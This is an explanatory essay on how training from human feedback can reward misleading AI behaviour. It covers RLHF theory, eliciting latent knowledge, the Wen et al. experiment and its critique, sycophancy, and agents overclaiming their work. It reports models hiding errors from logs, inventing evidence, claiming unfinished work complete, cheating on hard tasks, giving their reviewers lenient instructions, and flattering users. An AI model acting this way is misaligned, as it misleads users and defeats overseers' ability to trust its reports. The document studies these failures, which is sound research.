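| Tries NumPy with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF selects detailed logging, and the user loses half a point on average to get proof she didn't want. Filan suggested that this might be good more broadly, since a developer who worries about what an agent is doing learns more from detailed logs. That seems right, but it means that the user's values, which the definition takes as given, should have included a reward for being informed.

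A more trusting user gets a worse result. If she thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of meaning success, stopping looks worth 4.5 to her, and RLHF trains the agent never to install NumPy.

Lang and colleagues prove that these failures are general. If the policy that RLHF selects is not truly best, and the best policy is not one that RLHF would select, then the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same observations. The proof rests on a simple identity, in which bars mark averages over a policy's runs:

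$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

$\bar{E}^{+}$ is the overestimation error and $\bar{E}^{-}$ is the underestimation error. A policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the best one. The theorem therefore classifies the ways RLHF can go wrong here, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much value people lose.

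### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

A developer who knows how the user interprets a log could try to infer the true value of each run from the user's choices. When evaluators see everything, enough choices determine these values up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. This sometimes still works when evaluators see only part of what happens.

It works in the NumPy example. The user's choices among runs with unambiguous logs show what Python is worth to her without NumPy, so the developer knows that stopping adds 0. Her other choices show that she values a silent log at 0.5 points. If the developer also knows that she gives a quiet success a 10% chance, a quiet success must be worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 points to her.

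It fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can learn from her choices only that they average 10 points. Both could be worth 10, or a success with error messages on could be worth 0 and a success with them off could be worth 20. Under the second possibility the best policy hides errors, and no number of her choices can distinguish it from the first.

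In general, another value function $\tilde{G}$ fits the same choices as the true one $G$ exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}\,G' = 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and the second condition means that the difference $G'$ averages to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for every observation she could make. $G'$ must also be a sum of rewards for the states that a run passes through. That requirement rules out any alternative in the NumPy example. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough.

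They tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. A version of RLHF that used the evaluator's true beliefs found the best policy in three. It failed in one of the two CUDA cases, and the paper attributes its success in the other to luck, because ambiguity remained there too.

Real developers would know an evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small they must be depends on the case. In the NumPy example, a developer who assumes the evaluator's belief is 12% when it is actually 10% infers that success is worth 4.2 points, close to the true value of 5. If the evaluator's belief were 1% and the developer assumed 3%, the inferred value would be 1.7 points.

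People also don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only evaluators' expectations about the features they care about. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), builds a theory around such beliefs. This makes the method more realistic, but a developer still has to find out what those beliefs are.

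### Beliefs about what the system can do

An evaluator can see everything in two video clips and still not know how well the system will perform once training is over. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with two routes to its destination, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. An evaluator who watches the car complete both might prefer the short route. She is right if the trained car will drive perfectly, but if it will drive a little unsteadily, her preference teaches it to drive where a small mistake is fatal. An evaluator who underrates the car teaches it to take a detour it doesn't need.

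Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid of 49 squares with a goal and two cliff squares. They varied how often the agent was forced to move at random (the noise level), and a simulated evaluator chose between routes based on the noise level it assumed. With no noise, the average return was 7.9 when the evaluator assumed correctly and 3.5 when it assumed 50% noise. At 50% noise, the average return was −7.4 when the evaluator assumed correctly and −8.5 when it assumed no noise. The correct assumption gave the best return at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10% noise, where assuming no noise gave 3.1 and the correct assumption gave 1.5.

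They also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings. Participants compared 15 pairs of driving simulator clips. Each pair showed a faster style and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

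People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues describe the effect as small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either other group. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. The result is modest evidence that beliefs about ability influence ratings. They did not train a car on the answers, so the evidence that wrong beliefs make a policy worse comes from the simulation.

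### Why more time is not enough

Thinking for longer does little to reveal facts that evaluators cannot see. The user with the silent CUDA log can study it for an hour and still have two explanations that fit it equally well. A list of the commands the agent ran would show within seconds which explanation is right. The tenant could have reread her one clause for a week without learning about the rent condition on a later page.

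Reflection can still help indirectly. A user who thinks about how developers trained the agent may realise that training favours agents that don't report failures, and ask to see the commands. But she might only become more suspicious, which made things worse in the example with the unlikely installation. Lang and colleagues note that if she knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, its apparent and true values would agree on average. They regard this as unrealistic, and she would still need some source for her knowledge of the policy.

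A developer can test which problem is present by giving some evaluators more time and others more information, then comparing their verdicts. If only the extra information changes the verdicts, the developer should spend money on access to information. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators how the current policy behaves before they rate it. They warn that the footage must be representative, because a developer could steer the ratings with flattering clips. Developers can also delay ratings until some consequences are visible.

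### Asking the system what it knows

All of these remedies need someone to find the hidden facts, which the system often already has. For example, the agent that kept the CUDA error out of the log had access to the error. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report information it has that its evaluators lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary vault, in an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report of the same name.

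An AI system operates a vault and must protect the diamond inside. It predicts what a security camera will show after different sequences of actions, and searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, an extra component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

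But two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts what the system has worked out into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so they do equally well on training cases that people answer correctly. They differ only when tampering fools people, which is when developers need the reporter. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them.

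Christiano and colleagues describe how training on harder cases could fail. A person could plan the tampering herself and so know the right answer when other people don't, or AI assistants could help people understand more. Under each such proposal, the reporter could learn to simulate the better-informed person. It would then fail once the vault system exploits something that even this person doesn't understand. In the worst case, the system's model of the world might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond", so people wouldn't know how to check a translation. This problem is called *ontology mismatch*.

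Under the report's strict standard, a single plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method. The arguments show that better training answers don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training would usually produce a dishonest one. The report says it is unclear which kind ordinary training would produce.

An entry that received an honourable mention in ARC's later contest for solutions used pairs of imagined worlds with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This is not a complete solution as it stands, because a reporter could also give different answers based on an irrelevant detail that the camera misses.

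Recent theory supports the original worry. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that the system itself considers most probable. The paper examines training methods that judge a system only by its behaviour and do not favour some equally capable systems over others. No such method can guarantee honesty if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, even if all feedback in training is correct. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, any system that performs optimally by the training objective in all circumstances will give the evaluator's opinion rather than its own.

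The first theorem rules out certainty but doesn't estimate how likely dishonesty is. It also leaves room for methods that look inside a system or favour honest systems in some other way. Some evidence suggests that internal methods can work. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. However, the researchers knew the right answers, and nobody knows them in the cases that matter for ELK.

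*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different approach, in which developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to strong. After training, they ask it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond any evaluator it has encountered, but it might instead learn to satisfy a slightly more careful human.

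Researchers also need realistic systems to test such methods on. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to look for security flaws in code and withhold their findings when they judge that the overseer doesn't know the answer. The models otherwise cooperate and can still find the flaws. The strongest one resists attempts to extract its knowledge substantially better than earlier test models did.

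## Convincing answers and correct answers

Suppose the tenant had pasted in her whole forty-page contract and the assistant had still answered yes. She could then have found the condition about unpaid rent by reading, but not in two minutes. Many evaluators likewise have everything they need to catch a mistake, but catching it takes more time or effort than they can spend. An extra hour would help them a lot, though it was no use to the user with the silent CUDA log, so it matters what training does when evaluators don't get that extra time.

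### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this. In their reading task, a small language model had to choose between the correct answer to a question about a long passage and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. In their programming task, another small model had to write a program to solve a given problem.

The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had the passage and three minutes to decide, although reading a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the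 model before or after RLHF.

Two of the three training runs were on the reading task. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' replies. The third run was on the programming task and used the automatic score based on the two easiest tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the runs, but approval rose in all of them.

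| Training run | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. For reading, the evaluators' error rate before RLHF was only a little below the 50% they would get by flipping a coin, and in the first run it rose above 50% after RLHF.

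Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. People judging the reading answers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three runs, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. With only ten evaluators, the programming result just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

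Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not RLHF itself, made the other models' mistakes so persuasive.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it made up afterwards was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers saving money. Afterwards, it defended the same answer with invented quotations that named economists and gave precise figures for the benefit to national economies. An evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was right.

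Other arguments used real fragments of the passage, chosen to favour the wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked them up could be reassured. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy way to spot a bad answer.

The trained model's programs were harder to read than the original model's because they had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on following the code and relied on three to five tests of their own. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all of these tests, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but fooled people, while the original's passed 58.3% and did not. The trained model also made fewer of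 the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The researchers then tried to catch the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This method had almost perfectly detected 'sleeper agents', models that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a trigger. It did little better than chance on the RLHF models. Wen and colleagues conclude that unintended misleading behaviour may differ from the deliberately trained kind. A simpler possibility is that a small model's internal activity often doesn't register that its program is wrong, which would leave nothing for a probe to detect.

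### A reward model that never saw the story

The reward models for the reading task were never given the story, which is a serious problem for the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found this in the original code and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, so they could score an argument on how much it sounded like arguments that people had approved, but not on whether it was true to the story.

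The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-4o, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of them did not. So the policy was guessing most of the time, and its reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

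They then repaired the setup for the general reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before it answered. During training, the reward model's score rose and accuracy rose with it, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

Because several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues also tested the new setup with the previously missing text removed again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story probably explains most of the gain. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the score rises while accuracy falls, didn't return. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking, since the newer model or the new prompt must be part of the reason it disappeared. Their definition is also narrow. It excludes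 cases where the score rises while accuracy stays at chance, which is what Wen and colleagues were worried about.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story on purpose. They argue that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long text, and that judges in earlier studies hadn't seen the full text either. They also say that cutting off long inputs is common outside the richest companies. They still describe the result as unintended, but accept that others could draw the line between intended and unintended elsewhere. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier work had other information to go on. The experiment's own evaluators did have the passage, though only for three minutes, while the reward model didn't have it at all.

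In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues, who had a small academic computing budget, reran only one of the three training runs and repeated none of the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say models have already misled users in real products trained on users' reactions. They question how much this happens in ordinary RLHF with hired raters.

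The human results still stand, since no fault in the training code changes what the evaluators did. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF has this effect when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. By the covariance formula, training makes correct answers more common only if they tend to score higher, which they could hardly do when the reward model hadn't seen the story. A lab is unlikely to choose this setup, but it may end up in a similar position on questions too hard for anyone involved to answer.

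The programming result is more reliable, because the experiment's code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward came from running real tests. However, the code also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. Nobody has rerun this part without these limits.

In an RLHF experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. After the same training, four kinds of misleading language became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. These are measures of style, though, and a response full of weasel words can still be correct.

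### Apparent success on long tasks

The models in these experiments were small, and their outputs were short enough to judge in minutes. Current agents work for hours on software or research, and checking their work properly can take a person nearly as long. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described his experience with such agents in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and he thought they were improving faster at making work look good than at doing it.

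In one of Greenblatt's examples, an agent was asked to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and be interrupted partway. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and didn't implement the interruptions. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent described all this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

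In a similar case, an agent setting up new machines ran a script, got error messages, and reported that the job was done. Another agent built a set of puzzle questions that gave away part of the answer, then showed Greenblatt a tidy sample without comment. It pointed out the flaw as soon as he asked if there were any issues. On some very hard tasks with no automatic check, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

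Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to try to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training, along with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or sabotage work on purpose.

Greenblatt mostly blames how developers grade work that is hard to check. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent succeeds at one part of a task only half the time, and that a failed attempt is obvious and scores 0. If the agent instead skips that part and writes a confident summary, the grader catches the omission a quarter of the time and gives 0, but otherwise gives full marks. An honest attempt then averages 0.5 and a hidden omission averages 0.75, so training favours the omission. Training would favour honest attempts only if graders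 caught more than half of such omissions. An agent that admitted the omission would also score 0, unless the grader gave credit for honesty. Greenblatt's agents did tend to skip the parts where failure would have been obvious, but he infers the cause from their behaviour, since he has no access to Anthropic's training.

He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist where checking is hardest, for example on conceptual questions where human experts often disagree. This worries him because much AI safety research is of this kind, and he expects people to hand more and more of it to AI systems.

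All this is one user's experience, and he says it is unusual. He gives agents very difficult tasks and often lets them run unsupervised for a long time, which he thinks makes the problems more common and easier to see. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to have these problems much less often. He also changed projects around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't compare the two models cleanly.

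### When the reviewer believes the write-up

One remedy is to have a second AI system check the first one's work. Greenblatt did this routinely and found that it helped, especially on simple cases, but the reviewers often believed the write-ups. Some agents that hadn't done the work convinced a reviewer that they had, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. When agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that made the review more lenient.

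Reviewers' scores also sometimes tracked real progress surprisingly badly, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to merge several approaches to a problem. One approach had an excellent score because it was blatantly cheating, and the model merged it without clearly mentioning the cheating. When he asked, the model immediately said there was cheating, but by then he had wasted time tuning the result.

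He estimates that he solved about 80% of one issue and 50% of another by using checks tailored to the problem. Reviewers also seemed to be worse at judging a project when the agents on it had already been using reviews to decide what to work on, as one would expect from the argument about selection.

Reviewers do better when they compare a report with a record of what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector that breaks a report into separate claims and checks each against the agent's earlier messages and commands. On 419 reports from real coding sessions, it scored 93% on a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same records and only asked to find unfaithful claims. Nobody had trained the agents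 to get past the detector, so its accuracy could fall if developers used it as a training reward.

### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues also examined 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents to measure how common the problem is outside one person's projects. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or it went beyond what the record could support, so not all of these claims were false.

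In a separate set of 339 claims, the user had challenged the claim and the agent had admitted the problem. About 69% of these claims overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code had thrown away every instruction because each one began with a comment. Dealing with a case like this took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

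In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for the behaviour that Greenblatt had described. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fitted into each model's working memory. The agents had to review the files and report how they had chosen what to cover. The researchers then checked which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

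In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. It explicitly claimed that its review was complete in about 53% of these runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27%, and admitted it in only about a fifth. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

These false reports hid real failures. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew to look further.

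The study's authors acknowledge a bias. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't apply to agents' work in general. The study does show that models newer than those Greenblatt used still misreport demanding work. It can't show whether his forecasts were right, because they were about different tasks and had about seven months left to run.

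### Lack of skill or misdirected effort

Greenblatt writes that many people, especially at AI companies, think current models are well aligned in the sense that they really try to do what they should. He isn't sure how much of what he saw is misalignment and how much is lack of skill. An agent may say it has finished because it wrongly believes it has, a mistake a more capable agent would avoid.

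In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong. This pattern doesn't have to mean the agents were dishonest, because honest mistakes would lean towards overclaiming too. Random carelessness should sometimes make an agent too modest, but an agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will usually keep working, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will stop and say so.

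The file reviews are harder to explain this way. It is easy to judge whether an agent opened a file, and the answer was in the agent's own record. Smyth and colleagues also found no sign that more capable models in the Claude and GPT families reported incomplete reviews more honestly. When the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents, more reviews were complete, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading.

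The agents also admitted problems immediately when Greenblatt asked. He notes that an agent might confess just because a request to look for issues suggests that there are some. In the cases he describes, though, the confessions were accurate and specific. The agents had the information, or could quickly find it, and had left it out of their reports, so greater skill at the task wouldn't fix this. These omissions don't require an intention to deceive, and Greenblatt says he hasn't seen these models lie in a clear and obviously deliberate way.

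Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce such reports. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from work that only looked finished, as Greenblatt also suggests. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they said they had done. Training would then never have rewarded doing the work over merely claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only later, on longer and more tedious tasks. Developers would need better graders to fix the first problem and harder training tasks to fix the second.

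The study tests neither explanation, but it cites an admission by OpenAI that supports the first. OpenAI said its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models in the study still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so this remedy either didn't carry over to long file reviews or wasn't strong enough.

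### Two papers that looked finished

An agent can report its work honestly and still do it poorly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

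These reviews are about as close to considered judgement as research evaluation gets. The graders had spent months on the same question and took days over their reviews, whereas ordinary conference reviewers have a few hours and may not know the subject well. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents' work looked impressive. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented hardware, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the first, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work.

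Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent anything. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. On five occasions a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time. Lack of skill therefore seems the better explanation here, since the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests and didn't know what would count as a worthwhile finding. The setup also asked for honest verification, which may have helped. Greenblatt's agents often avoided such verification.

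The agents' AI reviewers were harder to fool than some of Greenblatt's. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal problems next to minor ones and usually returned a "weak reject" where the experts thought the paper should clearly be rejected. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little of interest was left. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

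Two papers are a very small sample, although a repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in similar ways. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers also point out that both papers were bad, so the strict AI reviewers may have been good judges or may have rejected everything.

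## Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy includes flattery as well as agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. If evaluators reward agreement for its own sake, training can make it more common, even on questions where they have all the facts and plenty of time. For example, a tenant who hopes her contract allows something might rate a yes above a no, even if she had the whole contract and a free afternoon to check it.

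Early demonstrations of sycophancy mostly used artificial prompts in which the user stated an opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or a poem if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "I'm really not sure".

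Those assistants are long out of date, but the study also looked for a cause in the training data, where later work still starts. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of human choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred a response, with the other features held fixed. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

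Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features of the reply people preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. Optimisation can enlarge an effect of that size. If people choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores it 0.24 points higher than the alternative. If agreeing replies start as 20% of the total, the reweighting formula raises their share to 29% at tilt strength 2 and 74% at tilt strength 10.

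Other features of a response can outweigh agreement. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations the model scored. Best-of-N sampling with this version gave more truthful responses, so the reward model could partly distinguish truth from flattery but gave truth too little weight by default.

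Some of people's apparent preference for flattery is a preference for agreement when they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf and two other datasets with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards unwarranted agreement seems to be real, but it varies with the topic, the user's openness and how the developers collected the ratings.

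### When the reward favours agreement

Whether a patchy preference turns into a biased reward depends on how the evaluators' choices average out. Shapira and colleagues work this out for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user, $y_1$, and those that correct the user, $y_0$. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can tell a reward model which sort to prefer. For each such pair they take the log-odds that evaluators choose agreement, and then average over the replies that the starting model would give:

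$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the evaluators' choices exactly and the data are unlimited, $B$ equals the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones. The reward then favours agreement if and only if $B$ is positive, in which case light optimisation makes agreement more common.

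Counting which side wins more often can give the wrong sign for $B$. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Evaluators then choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons. But $B$ is about −0.09, because the log-odds of a 1% win rate are much further from zero than those of a 60% win rate, so the reward slightly favours correction.

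Real choices rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that $B$ still guarantees a reward for agreement if it is well above the reward model's average error, but not if it is smaller. In one of their examples, with four possible replies, $B$ is 0.32, yet the fitted reward is 0.07 higher for correction than for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might favor agreement. An evaluator may not share the user's belief but pick the reply that seems kinder to the user, or may hold the same false belief and pick the reply that matches it. The second reason should matter most when users rate replies to their own prompts, so the researchers conjecture, but haven't tested, that training on these ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent evaluators.

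In tests of public reward models, agreeing with the user scored higher than correcting the user on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The 30% to 40% figure is less firm than it looks. Shapira and colleagues generated the agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user's stance, and the corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. The two sets probably also differ in tone, and they acknowledge that a reward model might score the agreeing replies higher just for their more encouraging style. Also, not all the prompts contain a factual mistake. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

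### A penalty on agreement

To stop training from amplifying agreement, Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, in KL divergence, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief. In the notation used earlier for tilt strength, $t$, the right penalty for a prompt is

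$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{t r}$ among agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average among correcting replies. In the tenancy example, every confident yes scored one point above the other replies. The penalty is then exactly one point at any tilt strength, and the share of yeses stays at 20%.

The calculation is more complicated when a few agreeing replies have very high scores. In the earlier example, where replies with the trait mostly score half a point low but occasionally five points high, the right penalty is 0 at tilt strength 0.5, about 0.73 at strength 1 and about 2.70 at strength 2. A developer who trains at a higher strength therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

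Even a perfect penalty of this kind would only keep agreement at its starting level, so the tenant would still get a wrong yes a fifth of the time. The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement and someone who knows which users are mistaken. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal from the reward.

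Some researchers propose relying less on human ratings and more on written rules or oversight by models, but whether this reduces sycophancy depends heavily on the method. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven ways of training a model to agree with itself. None needs human labels, and most use the model's own outputs as targets. For the sycophancy tests, they first trained models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Each of the seven methods reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse, although several of them usually reduced other faults, such as reward hacking. Agreement was a stable habit in these models, and consistency training can reinforce stable habits whether they are good or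 bad.

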